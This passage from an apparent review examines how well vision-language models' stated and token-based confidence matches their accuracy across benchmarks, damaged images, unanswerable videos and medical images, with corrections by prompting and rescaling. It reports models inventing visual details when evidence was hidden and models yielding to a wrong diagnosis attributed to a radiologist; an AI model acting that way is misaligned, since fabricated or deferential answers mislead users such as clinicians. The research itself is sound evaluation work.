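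o3 is the one model whose confidence certainly fell. Its mean confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE in either direction, so it must lie between 67.3% and 81.9% on the perception questions and between 32.5% and 50.9% on the adaptation questions. That is a drop of at least 16 points, whatever the bins look like. o4-mini's ceiling also falls on the adaptation questions, to 68.5%, but it stays at 85% or higher on the two math benchmarks, where o4-mini gets only about half the answers right.

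The table omits Visual SimpleQA, whose ECE ignores the questions a model declined. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, accuracy plus ECE comes to 57.4% there, about 30 points below the model's usual confidence of 88%. The gap is probably due to the model declining many questions rather than being less confident. If its confidence on the rest was still 88%, declining about half would produce the published figures.

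### The same problem as a picture and as text

Comparing benchmarks is a rough way to test the effect of difficulty, because benchmarks also differ in subject and format. IsoBench, which Xuan and colleagues also used, allows a closer comparison. It presents the same problem as an image and as text, with the same instructions. A mathematical function appears as a plot or a formula, a chess game as a picture of the board or a list of moves, and a network as a drawing or a table of connections.

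| Model | ECE, image | ECE, text |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | 0.364 | 0.120 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 0.411 | 0.372 |
| InternVL3 78B | 0.412 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 0.462 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.467 | 0.284 |

Nine of the ten models have a higher ECE on images. Within the four subject areas (mathematics, games, science and algorithms), the image version has the higher ECE in 35 of 40 comparisons.

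o3's better score on images is probably an artefact of pooling. Its ECE on images is 0.037 overall but 0.088 in mathematics, 0.162 in games, 0.094 in science and 0.034 in algorithms. The pooled figure can be so low only if o3 was overconfident in some areas and underconfident in others, and the errors cancelled when their answers shared a bin. A simple average over the four areas is 0.095 for images and 0.095 for text. So o3 handled the two forms about equally well, which is still better than most of the others managed.

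Accuracy again explains much of the gap. Xuan and colleagues say that the text versions of the math problems were relatively easy for the models, which did noticeably worse on the plots. Qwen2.5-VL 72B has an ECE of 0.008 on the formulas and 0.353 on the plots. A model that stated nearly 100% confidence on everything would have similar ECEs if it solved almost all the formulas and about 60% of the plots. Qwen2.5-VL 72B solved 60.3% of the plots.

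The paper also gives that model's accuracy on the images in the other three areas, so the calculation can be repeated. Accuracy plus ECE is 95.6% in mathematics, 96.5% in games and 98.8% in algorithms, although the model got only 24.1% of the games questions right. In science the sum is 100.6%. Mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the model must have been underconfident in at least one bin there.

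The hardest IsoBench task is to find the best first move in a chess puzzle. Even the strongest models solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles, and only o3 was moderately well calibrated on them.

Xuan and colleagues also tested a version of MMMU-Pro that puts the whole question inside the image, as in a photograph of an exam paper. Accuracy and calibration both got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini. The instruction-tuned models had ECEs above 0.4, whereas GPT-4.1 had 0.321 when it got the question as text. Because accuracy also fell, the higher ECEs don't show that the models' confidence changed. The models may have read the question less well and stated the same confidence as before.

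### Noisy, blurred and compressed photographs

A bad image is a fairer test of self-assessment than a hard question, because the model could in principle see that something is wrong with it. The first study to try this with stated confidence was by Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*. They tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, all models from 2023 and early 2024, with three sets of questions:

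- 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, such as the color of a plane.
- 29 hard questions from Japanese Uncertain Scenes.
- 13 counting questions from the same collection, for which the models had to give a 95% confidence interval.

The researchers damaged each photograph separately with random (Gaussian) noise, out-of-focus blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. With the originals, this gave 16 versions of every question and more than 3,700 answers from the three models. They marked all the answers by hand and left refusals out of the scores, whereas Groot and Valdenegro-Toro had counted refusals as wrong answers at 0% confidence.

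On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as image damage increased, and confidence hardly changed. All three models were overconfident on average at every level of damage. On the hard questions, accuracy was lower and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew more clearly. In one example, GPT-4V was asked what was on a sheep and correctly answered, with 95% confidence, that there was a tag on its ear. When moderate noise was added to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual, still with 95% confidence.

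In another example, confidence did fall. Claude recognised a bridge in Kyoto in the original photograph but placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy when the blur was heavy. At the heaviest blur, its confidence fell to 60%, lower than usual but still high for a picture in which it could no longer make out the bridge.

Borszukovszki and colleagues fitted a straight line to ECE against severity for each model and type of damage. The table shows R², the share of the variation in ECE that the line explains.

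| Damage | Easy: Claude | Easy: Gemini | Easy: GPT-4V | Hard: Claude | Hard: Gemini | Hard: GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Blur | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| JPEG compression | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

R² measures how regular a trend is, not how steep, and each of these lines is fitted to at most six points. With six points, a line fitted to unrelated numbers reaches an R² of about 0.66 one time in twenty. All nine lines for the hard questions exceed that, but only two of the nine for the easy questions do. Calibration probably worsened with severity on the hard questions. On the easy ones, the only evidence that it did is for Claude and Gemini with image noise.

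Refusals make the result even harder to interpret. They became more common as the images got worse, which left fewer answers to score, and ECE tends to rise as a sample shrinks. But a model that refuses the worst images also avoids its most likely mistakes. GPT-4V had the lowest ECE on both sets of questions, and it refused far more often than the other two models on the hard set. Some of its advantage may come from choosing what to answer, which is useful but is a different skill from stating accurate confidence.

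The kind of damage mattered too. The models were more likely to notice heavy blur and refuse. They sometimes took noise for part of the scene, and in a few cases they described a noisy photograph as a pointillist painting. (The paper's ethics section claims the opposite for GPT-4V, that it can detect noise but not other damage.)

On counting questions, the models' 95% intervals contained the true count less than 25% of the time in most conditions, including with undamaged photographs, so damage had little room to make the results worse. The models' best guesses were often reasonably close, but the intervals around them were too narrow. The models also rarely declined to answer. Out of 208 counting queries each, GPT-4V refused nine, Gemini two and Claude none. One question was impossible to answer because it asked for the number of bamboo trees in a photograph that doesn't show the trunks.

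Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, report the same pattern more starkly. They added more and more noise to the part of an image needed to answer the question. Accuracy fell sharply, but mean confidence stayed almost level.

A caption in the paper calls this the model's "self-reported certainty", but the paper's measure of confidence uses token probabilities. For each token in the reply, it takes the $k$ most likely candidates, averages their negative log-probabilities, and then averages the result over the whole reply. The value rises when the model strongly prefers one word, because the runners-up then have tiny probabilities. With two candidates, a split of 99% to 1% scores 2.3 and an even split scores 0.69. (The paper says that a lower value means more certainty, which is backwards whenever $k$ is above 1, and its own diagram labels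 17.3 as high and 15.2 as low.)

The experiment shows that the score doesn't respond to losing the evidence. The distance between the two curves isn't a calibration error, because the score isn't a probability of being right. The lack of response may be partly due to averaging over tokens. Most tokens in a long reply are ordinary wording that the model can predict with or without a clear image, and they would outweigh the few that depend on the missing detail.

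Chen and colleagues found that confidence fell with noise when they measured it from the answers. They added Gaussian noise to pictures of living things and asked multiple-choice questions about the species' habits. The probability of the chosen option letter was lower for noisier images and rose again as they added sentences describing the species. For open-ended questions, they sampled several answers and found that their meanings differed more when the image was noisier. They tracked only uncertainty in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether confidence fell as much as accuracy.

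In Ferdous's food photographs, severe low light changed the 7B model's token probabilities but barely changed the 2B model's token probabilities or stated confidence.

### Questions with no answer

In the extreme case, the image doesn't contain the answer, and a good model should decline to answer or give a very low confidence. *Dr. No* (2026) describes two benchmarks that create such cases by editing ordinary questions. UNK-VQA changes a noun or an attribute in the question, or pairs the question with the wrong scene. MM-UPD removes the right option from the list, replaces all the options with irrelevant ones, or asks a question that doesn't fit the image.

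To build their "I don't know" dataset, Chen and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. They then checked whether the model declined the other questions. LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-13B answered every question on all five sets, including tens of thousands they were likely to get wrong.

The results changed when the prompt told the models to say so if they didn't know the answer. The table shows how often LLaVA-7B then declined to answer.

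| Question set | Declined, of questions it didn't know | Declined, of questions it knew |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 27% | 7% |
| SEED-Bench | 21% | 10% |
| MobileVQA (open answers) | 64% | 23% |
| PathVQA (pathology, open answers) | 59% | 48% |

On MMBench, the invitation to decline made the model somewhat selective. On PathVQA it mostly made the model more reluctant to answer, since the model also declined nearly half of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. The rule for "known" is also strict. A question the model gets right nine times in ten counts as unknown, so answering it counts against the model, even though stating 90% confidence would be ideal.

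For questions that no model could know, Chen and colleagues collected news stories and pictures from July 2024 and had GPT-3.5 turn them into 20,968 multiple-choice questions. They tried 1,000 of these on two commercial models released before then. GPT-4o declined 6.1% of them unprompted and 69.7% when invited to. Claude 3 Haiku went from 13.3% to 67.7%. (LLaVA-7B declined either 57% or 43% of the full set when invited. The counts in the paper give 57%, but the percentage printed beside them is 42.82%, which is exactly the share that the counts show it answering.)

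The jump for GPT-4o is large, but the test has no answerable news questions to compare with. A model that declined 70% of all questions, answerable or not, would get the same score. The questions are also only assumed to be unanswerable, and some news pictures may give the answer away. So the result shows that the prompt strongly affects whether a model declines, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model declines the right questions.

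*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) fixed this by pairing every unanswerable question with a matching answerable one. It has 1,404 pairs of short videos made with a physics simulator. In some pairs, both videos show the same event, such as a ball rolling toward a wall, but in one of them an opaque screen hides the outcome. In others, the event is chaotic, such as dice tumbling down steps, and one video stops before the event ends. In the rest, the video is the same, but one of the two questions has no answer, such as how much a color weighs.

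They tested sixteen models with a plain prompt and with a guided one, which told the model not to guess and to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. A panel of three models, including Qwen3-VL Instruct from the sixteen under test, judged whether each reply was an answer or a refusal. The score is

$$\text{PECS} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\; d_{\text{un}} - d_{\text{an}}),$$

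where accuracy is the share of answerable questions the model gets right, and $d_{\text{un}}$ and $d_{\text{an}}$ are the shares of unanswerable and answerable questions it declines. A model that always answers scores zero, and so does one that always declines.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, plain → guided | Answerable questions declined, plain → guided |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% |
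| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 38% → 66% | 1.4% → 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 29% → 74% | 1.4% → 5.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% → 57% | 0.6% → 1.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% → 34% | 0.1% → 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% |

With the plain prompt, the best score was only 0.292, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The guided prompt raised the best score to 0.568, for a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with less reasoning. With the guided prompt, the larger models declined only a few more of the answerable questions and were about as accurate as before. This is much better evidence than the news questions provided that models invited to decline can do so selectively. But not all models did, since Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, declined a quarter of the questions it should have answered.

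The plain prompt may make the models look worse than they would be in ordinary use. It describes the model as part of a robot whose control decisions depend on the model's output, and it ends by asking for a final answer, so a model that follows instructions closely may pick one.

When the models did answer an unanswerable question, they usually made up visual details. Pramono and colleagues classified about 100 such replies from each of six models and found invented observations in 87–99% of them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described an object entering from the right, hitting a wall at 3.2 seconds and bouncing back, although the object's movement was completely hidden.

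The models declined to answer much more often when the missing evidence was obvious. With the plain prompt, they declined 27.0% of the time in three kinds of scene where something clearly blocks the view, such as a tunnel that two balls enter, and 4.9% of the time in the twelve other kinds of hidden-outcome scene. When asked whether a block slides off a surface, they never declined with the plain prompt and declined only 3.8% of the time with the guided one. This resembles the difference between blur and noise in the photographs, where the models tended to refuse when the damage was easy to recognise.

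Pramono and colleagues also report that models detect impossible questions about four times as often as missing visual evidence. The size of that gap is doubtful because it comes from the paper's original evaluation, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 15.1% of the hidden-outcome videos. In the paper's detailed results, it declined 44.1% of them and 40.8% of the matching questions about details that nobody could observe, so its gap disappears. Most of the other models still have a gap. Qwen3-VL Instruct, for example, declined 13.5% of the hidden-outcome videos and 44.9% of the questions about unobservable details. The gap is widest for the chaotic scenes, but the impossible questions about those scenes are often nonsense, such as asking for the weight of a color, and a model can reject them without looking at the video.

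Reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models declined unanswerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49% of them with reasoning and 34% without it, but Qwen3-VL Thinking declined fewer than the Instruct version. In about a quarter of the Thinking model's failures, its reasoning trace contained doubts that the answer omitted.

*TRAPSBench* measures refusals and doesn't collect numerical confidence ratings. The judges counted a hedged answer as an answer, so a model that would have stated 30% confidence in its guess gets the same mark as one that would have stated 95%. The results therefore can't show how well calibrated the models would have been on these videos, but they suggest that a model may be confident enough to answer by default even when it has information that should make it hesitate.

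Pramono and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations to tell unanswerable videos from matched answerable ones, then tested each probe on a kind of video or question it wasn't trained on. AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layer for each test after seeing the results. The probes worked about as well on questions the model had answered wrongly instead of declining.

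They then added the direction that separates the two kinds of video to the model's activations while it answered questions it should have been able to answer easily. This raised refusals from 11% to 54% with the guided prompt but only from 0% to 1% with the plain prompt, so in this model the instruction to answer almost completely outweighed the internal signal. The same test on LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B raised refusals to about 50% with either prompt, and Gemma 4 E4B fell between the two models.

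## Does calibration differ between subject areas?

Calibration differs widely between subject areas, but much of the variation probably comes from differences in accuracy. One model can have an ECE below 0.06 on everyday knowledge and above 0.7 on geometry if it states similar confidence on both but gets far fewer geometry questions right. In medicine, the best-studied area, every open model in the largest study was overconfident, and model size made little difference. Corrections fitted in one area don't reliably work in another.

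### One model on twelve benchmarks

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* is mainly about whether confidence reflects a model's reasoning, but it also reports the calibration of two sizes of Qwen3-VL on twelve benchmarks. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Benchmark | Questions | ECE, 8B | AUROC, 8B | ECE, 4B | AUROC, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | common sense and world knowledge | 0.057 | 0.642 | 0.022 | 0.584 |
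| MMK12 | school science and math | 0.301 | 0.506 | 0.432 | 0.468 |
| LogicVista | logical reasoning | 0.308 | 0.580 | 0.315 | 0.615 |
| GQA | multi-step questions about photographs | 0.338 | 0.610 | 0.200 | 0.624 |
| MathVerse | math with diagrams | 0.372 | 0.504 | 0.561 | 0.416 |
| WeMath | math, split into sub-problems | 0.388 | 0.567 | 0.268 | 0.593 |
| MM-Vet | tasks that combine several skills | 0.405 | 0.629 | 0.317 | 0.695 |
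| MathVision | competition math | 0.428 | 0.527 | 0.794 | 0.501 |
| MathVista | mixed visual math | 0.459 | 0.574 | 0.254 | 0.566 |
| DynaMath | math with varied numbers and figures | 0.460 | 0.576 | 0.423 | 0.513 |
| MMMU-Pro | exam questions from many disciplines | 0.518 | 0.579 | 0.474 | 0.610 |
| Geo3K | high-school geometry | 0.734 | 0.556 | 0.773 | 0.504 |

The 8B model's ECE is 13 times higher on Geo3K than on A-OKVQA. The paper doesn't give accuracies for these benchmarks, but if the model was overconfident in every bin on Geo3K, its ECE implies that its accuracy there was at most 26.6% and its mean confidence was at least 73.4%.

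A model that stated 90% confidence on every question would produce both ECEs if it answered 84% of the A-OKVQA questions and 17% of the Geo3K questions correctly. A difference in accuracy alone could therefore explain the whole gap in ECE, but these figures don't show whether it did, because the model's confidence may also have differed between the two datasets.

AUROC doesn't depend on accuracy in this way, and it varies much less. For the 8B model, it was between 0.504 and 0.642 on all twelve benchmarks, so stated confidence was a weak predictor of errors in every subject, even on A-OKVQA.

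The 4B and 8B models' calibration rankings of the datasets differ a lot, with a rank correlation of 0.51, which gives little support to the idea that some subjects are inherently harder to calibrate. Both models are best calibrated on A-OKVQA and among their worst on Geo3K, but the other datasets vary more. The 4B model's ECE is three times higher on MathVision than on MathVista, while the 8B model's is about the same on both. A-OKVQA and GQA both ask about ordinary scenes, yet the 8B model's ECE is 0.057 on A-OKVQA and 0.338 on GQA. Difficulty and the type of answer required may matter more than the topic.

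The individual numbers also need some caution. The 8B model's figures for ten of the benchmarks (all except GQA and MM-Vet) come from an earlier evaluation and average 0.402 for ECE and 0.561 for AUROC. Another table of results in the paper lists averages of 0.275 and 0.664 for the same model over ten benchmarks, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Medical images

Studies of medical questions have published accuracy and confidence side by side, which makes it easier to separate the two. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, from April 2026, tested eight open models on 2,012 questions about medical images, mostly radiology scans. Of these questions, 670 were yes/no and 1,342 were open-ended. They came from the VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019 collections and covered topics such as the type of scan, the organ shown and whether anything was abnormal.

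In the main results, confidence is based on how consistently each model answered, not on stated confidence or token probabilities. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of replies that gave the most common answer. A small language model judged which free-text answers meant the same thing.

The last two columns give mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

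| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Overconfidence, yes/no | Overconfidence, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.316 | 22.4 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.340 | 21.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.307 | 21.2 | 34.9 |
| InternVL3 2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.227 | 16.2 | 24.9 |
| InternVL3 8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.204 | 12.8 | 22.5 |
| InternVL3 38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.231 | 6.7 | 29.4 |
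| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.213 | 10.6 | 25.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.285 | 18.8 | 35.4 |

Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 points overall, and more so on the open-ended questions. Part of that difference comes from the format. A model that guesses on yes/no questions gets about half right, so it can be overconfident by at most about 50 points, but the gap can be larger on open-ended questions because a model can get nearly all of them wrong.

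Larger models were no better calibrated. From 2B to 32B, Qwen3-VL gained 9 points in both accuracy and confidence, so its ECE hardly changed. InternVL3 38B looks worse than the 8B version only because of VQA-Med, where its accuracy was 23.0%, half that of the 8B model. Its ECE was slightly lower on the other two collections. LLaVA-NeXT is the only family in which the larger model had a higher ECE on all three collections.

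The same small language model also marked the open-ended answers as right or wrong, and its mistakes probably make the overconfidence look slightly worse than it was. The researchers compared three automatic judges on 500 answers, then had a human expert check 125 of them, including all 55 on which the judges disagreed. The study's judge had rejected 19 answers that the expert accepted and accepted 6 that the expert rejected. Across the 500 answers, these errors would lower measured accuracy by about three points, far too little to explain the gaps in the table.

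The three collections differ in difficulty, so they also show whether confidence follows accuracy within one subject. Qwen3-VL 8B answered 61.9% of the open-ended questions correctly on SLAKE and 41.3% on VQA-Med, but its confidence fell only from 95.0% to 89.9%. Its ECE rose from 0.339 to 0.488, mainly because its accuracy was lower.

By contrast, InternVL3 8B's confidence fell by 24 points between the same two collections, close to the 22-point fall in its accuracy. It was still overconfident by about 20 points on both, but agreement between its answers tracked the difficulty of the questions much better.

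The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. With the simplest prompt, ECE was between 0.150 and 0.376 on the yes/no questions and between 0.321 and 0.556 on the open-ended ones. Qwen3-VL 8B's ECEs of 0.184 and 0.363 are within the range of its scores on the twelve general benchmarks, so medicine doesn't seem to be an unusually bad subject for that model. This comparison is only rough, however, because the two studies used different prompts and confidence scales.

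The group behind the noise experiment on token-based confidence had already studied stated confidence in medicine. Du, Wang and colleagues, in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2025), put 1,179 closed-ended questions to four models of a similar age, two of which had medical training. In one example, a model looked at a chest CT scan and said with a confidence of 10 out of 10 that it contained a liver, which was wrong. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC, for the plain prompt:

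| Model | Med-VQA | VQA-RAD | SLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 7B (medical) | 0.477 / 0.48 | 0.394 / 0.51 | 0.457 / 0.49 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.259 / 0.57 | 0.352 / 0.55 | 0.370 / 0.57 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.251 / 0.51 | 0.303 / 0.50 | 0.269 / 0.54 |
| MedVLM-R1 (medical) | 0.208 / 0.49 | 0.256 / 0.55 | 0.305 / 0.45 |

Du and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence for three of the models and found the largest gap for LLaVA-Med. The paper doesn't list the accuracies, but if LLaVA-Med was overconfident in every bin on Med-VQA, it can't have got more than 52% right, which is about as good as guessing on yes/no questions.

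Confidence did not reliably separate correct answers from wrong ones in either medical or general models, since every AUROC is between 0.45 and 0.57. The paper's formula counts ties as zero, which would push AUROC toward zero when confidence is nearly constant. But LLaVA-Med scored exactly 0.50 on all three collections with another prompt, so the software probably counted ties as half. Du and colleagues suggest that medical fine-tuning may harm calibration, although MedVLM-R1, which also had medical training, has the lowest average ECE.

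The two studies agree closely where they overlap. LLaVA-NeXT 7B's ECE for stated confidence on closed questions was 0.352 on VQA-RAD and 0.370 on SLAKE in the 2025 study, and 0.357 and 0.377 in the 2026 study. The agreement is reassuring because different teams collected the answers, although both used essentially the same prompt.

### Commercial assistants on clinical cases

The models in those studies are open and mostly small. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested four commercial models on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had five possible answers and usually several images, always including an ultrasound scan. The models gave an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100%. These are the results for each model's first reply:

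| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.208 | 0.229 | 0.53 (0.44–0.63) |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.176 | 0.230 | 0.72 (0.61–0.83) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.9% | 0.340 | 0.339 | 0.71 (0.60–0.81) |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.468 | 0.459 | 0.60 (0.49–0.70) |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, but its confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was much less accurate, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as GPT-5's did. The ranking therefore depends on whether a user cares more about accuracy or about knowing when to check an answer.

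All four models would have had better (lower) Brier scores if they had stated their own overall accuracy as their confidence on every case. GPT-5 would have stated 67% each time and scored 0.221 instead of 0.230. GPT-4o would have scored 0.246 instead of 0.459. With only 94 cases, GPT-5's difference is too small to mean much, but GPT-4o's is large enough to matter.

The quizzes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Han and colleagues compared cases published before February 2025 with later ones and found no significant difference in accuracy. The later group had only 22 cases, so the check could have missed a moderate effect.

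In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) examined how a user's suggestion of a wrong diagnosis affects accuracy and confidence. In March 2026, they gave ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 100 cases with images and 100 described only in text, all in Turkish. Each model saw every case three times in separate sessions: with no hint, with a hint toward a plausible wrong diagnosis, and with the same diagnosis attributed to a radiologist.

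Without a hint, the models' accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.0%. When the hint was a wrong diagnosis attributed to a radiologist, accuracy fell to between 28.5% and 44.0%. In that condition, the models' stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The confidence result pools image and text cases, so it may not describe images alone, though the researchers found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the two.

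Older models did badly on children's wrist X-rays. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each image showed a fracture and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini's confidence was 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude's average confidence was 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong.

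GPT-4o gave high numbers with most "yes" answers and low numbers with most "no" answers, so it may have been stating the chance of a fracture instead of the chance that it was right. Its higher average when it was wrong (65.4, compared with 56.1 when it was right) therefore may not mean that it was more confident in its errors. Prompts that ask for confidence in a yes/no diagnosis should specify which of the two probabilities to give.

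*Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, a study of breast tissue slides, also found that confidence gave little information about correctness in one test condition. The models' accuracy was about 50% and their mean confidence was 67.6, with only a 0.8-point difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

### How clinicians compare

Doctors are the obvious standard for judging VLMs' calibration on medical images, but no published study appears to have had clinicians and VLMs rate their confidence on the same images. In Han and colleagues' study, the quiz site's subscribers, mainly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59% per case. They didn't rate their confidence, and the paper lists comparing it with the models' confidence as future work.

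Clinicians' confidence can help predict whether they are right. In *Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors*, two radiologists judged MRI scans and rated their confidence. They were right in 25 of the 26 readings they gave the highest confidence rating and in 49 of the other 74.

These counts give an AUROC of 0.65, slightly below GPT-5's 0.72 on the ultrasound quizzes. This doesn't show that GPT-5 judges its own answers better than radiologists do, because the tasks differ and the radiologists' confidence has only two levels here, which limits the AUROC. The radiologists' high-confidence readings would still be useful in practice, because they were 96% accurate and made up a quarter of all readings.

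### Using a correction in another area

The simplest way to correct overconfidence is to measure it on one set of questions and lower the model's confidence on later ones by that amount. This works only if the gap between confidence and accuracy is about the same on both sets. Qwen3-VL 8B was overconfident by 33 points on SLAKE's open-ended questions and by about 48 on VQA-Med, so a correction fitted on SLAKE would leave it overconfident by about 15 points on VQA-Med. The gap can also vary with question type, as with InternVL3 38B, which was overconfident by 7 points on yes/no questions and by 29 on open-ended ones.

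*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* tests a correction fitted on one of the three collections by applying it to the others. It reports that the choice of collection made relatively little difference, and that fitting on a collection's own questions was not always best. The correction combines the confidence with a score for how likely the answer is to be a hallucination, so the result may not apply to a simple rescaling of confidence. The test also used only medical images.

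The nearest test across subjects concerns training instead of rescaling. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* compares Qwen3-VL with versions that researchers had trained to state better calibrated confidence. On the ten main benchmarks, most of which test math, the training cut the 8B model's average ECE from 0.402 to 0.081 and raised its AUROC from 0.561 to 0.768. The results on the two broader benchmarks were much worse:

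| Model and benchmark | ECE, before → after training | AUROC, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, MM-Vet | 0.317 → 0.352 | 0.695 → 0.707 |
| 4B, GQA | 0.200 → 0.223 | 0.624 → 0.614 |
| 8B, MM-Vet | 0.405 → 0.344 | 0.629 → 0.627 |
| 8B, GQA | 0.338 → 0.246 | 0.610 → 0.600 |

The 4B model's ECE got slightly worse on both benchmarks. The 8B model's ECE improved but was still three to four times its average on the ten main benchmarks. AUROC barely changed in all four cases, so the trained models were about as good as before at picking out their wrong answers. The paper took the main results from earlier work, so some of the contrast may come from differences between the evaluations. Still, a low ECE on math questions is not enough to predict a low ECE on questions about ordinary photographs.

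## Can prompting or rescaling correct the confidence after training?

Rescaling can remove most of a VLM's average overconfidence if someone has marked the model's answers to about a hundred similar questions. Prompting does much less. In a test by Xuan and colleagues, the best of three prompting methods lowered a large model's expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.431 to 0.365. Rescaling can't improve how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Improving that requires a second source of information, such as how much the model's answers vary when the image changes slightly.

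### Asking for the confidence differently

With the plain prompt in Xuan and colleagues' study, the model reasons, answers and states its confidence in a single reply. They compared this with three other methods:

- In top-K prompting, the evaluator keeps the most confident of several candidate answers. Asked for the maximum flow through a drawn network, a model might reply 12 at 60%, 10 at 30% and 9 at 10%, which counts as an answer of 12 at 60%. Listing the alternatives may lead the model to leave some probability for them.
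- In self-reflection, the evaluator asks for a confidence only in a second round, when the answer is already there to be checked.
- Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting (VCAP), which Xuan and colleagues introduced, also takes two rounds. First, the model describes the image in detail and rates its confidence in the description. Then it answers the question and states a confidence, with the earlier rating still in the conversation. The aim is for doubts about the picture to carry over to the answer.

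They tested the methods on the image version of IsoBench with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL:

| Prompt | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | Accuracy, 72B | ECE, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.7% | 0.467 | 53.7% | 0.431 |
| Top-K | 49.6% | 0.462 | 51.1% | 0.447 |
| Self-reflection | 47.7% | 0.436 | 52.3% | 0.402 |
| VCAP | 49.2% | 0.424 | 57.0% | 0.365 |

VCAP has the lowest ECE for both models, but most of the miscalibration remains. Mean confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE, and for the 72B model this limit falls only from 96.8% to 93.5%. If the true mean is close to the limit, the model still stated about 93% confidence on average while getting 57% of the answers right.

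About half of the improvement in the 72B model's expected calibration error (ECE) comes from its higher accuracy. Self-reflection seems to have lowered the model's confidence slightly more than VCAP did, to at most 92.5%, but the model's accuracy also fell.

VCAP helped the 72B model most in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 60.3% to 66.1% and ECE fell from 0.353 to 0.261. On games, self-reflection had the lowest ECE for both models. Describing a plot before answering may itself help the model read it. The comparison doesn't include a version in which the model describes the image without rating its description, so we can't tell from it whether the visual rating contributes anything.

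*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* tested a wider range of prompts on medical images, including step-by-step reasoning, a threat of punishment for confident mistakes, verbal confidence scales, top-K and a two-stage method similar to self-reflection. Only the top-K variants consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On open-ended questions, top-K lowered ECE from 0.419 to 0.356. It did not bring a similar improvement for Qwen2.5-VL 72B on IsoBench, so its effect seems to depend on the model or the task.

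More elaborate prompts also use more output tokens. On open-ended medical questions, a plain answer with a stated confidence took about 40 tokens, a top-K reply took 92, and the two-stage method took 168. Sampling ten short answers to see whether they agreed took 72 in total.

### Searching for a better prompt

Instead of designing a prompt by hand, Chen and colleagues searched for one automatically. They worked with token-based confidence and changed only the end of the prompt, for example from "Answer:" to "This answer might be:". The search has four steps:

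1. Start with a few candidate endings.
2. Have GPT-3.5 write similar ones.
3. Try each ending on questions with known answers, and measure accuracy and ECE.
4. Group the endings by accuracy, rank those in each group by ECE, keep the best few and repeat from step 2.

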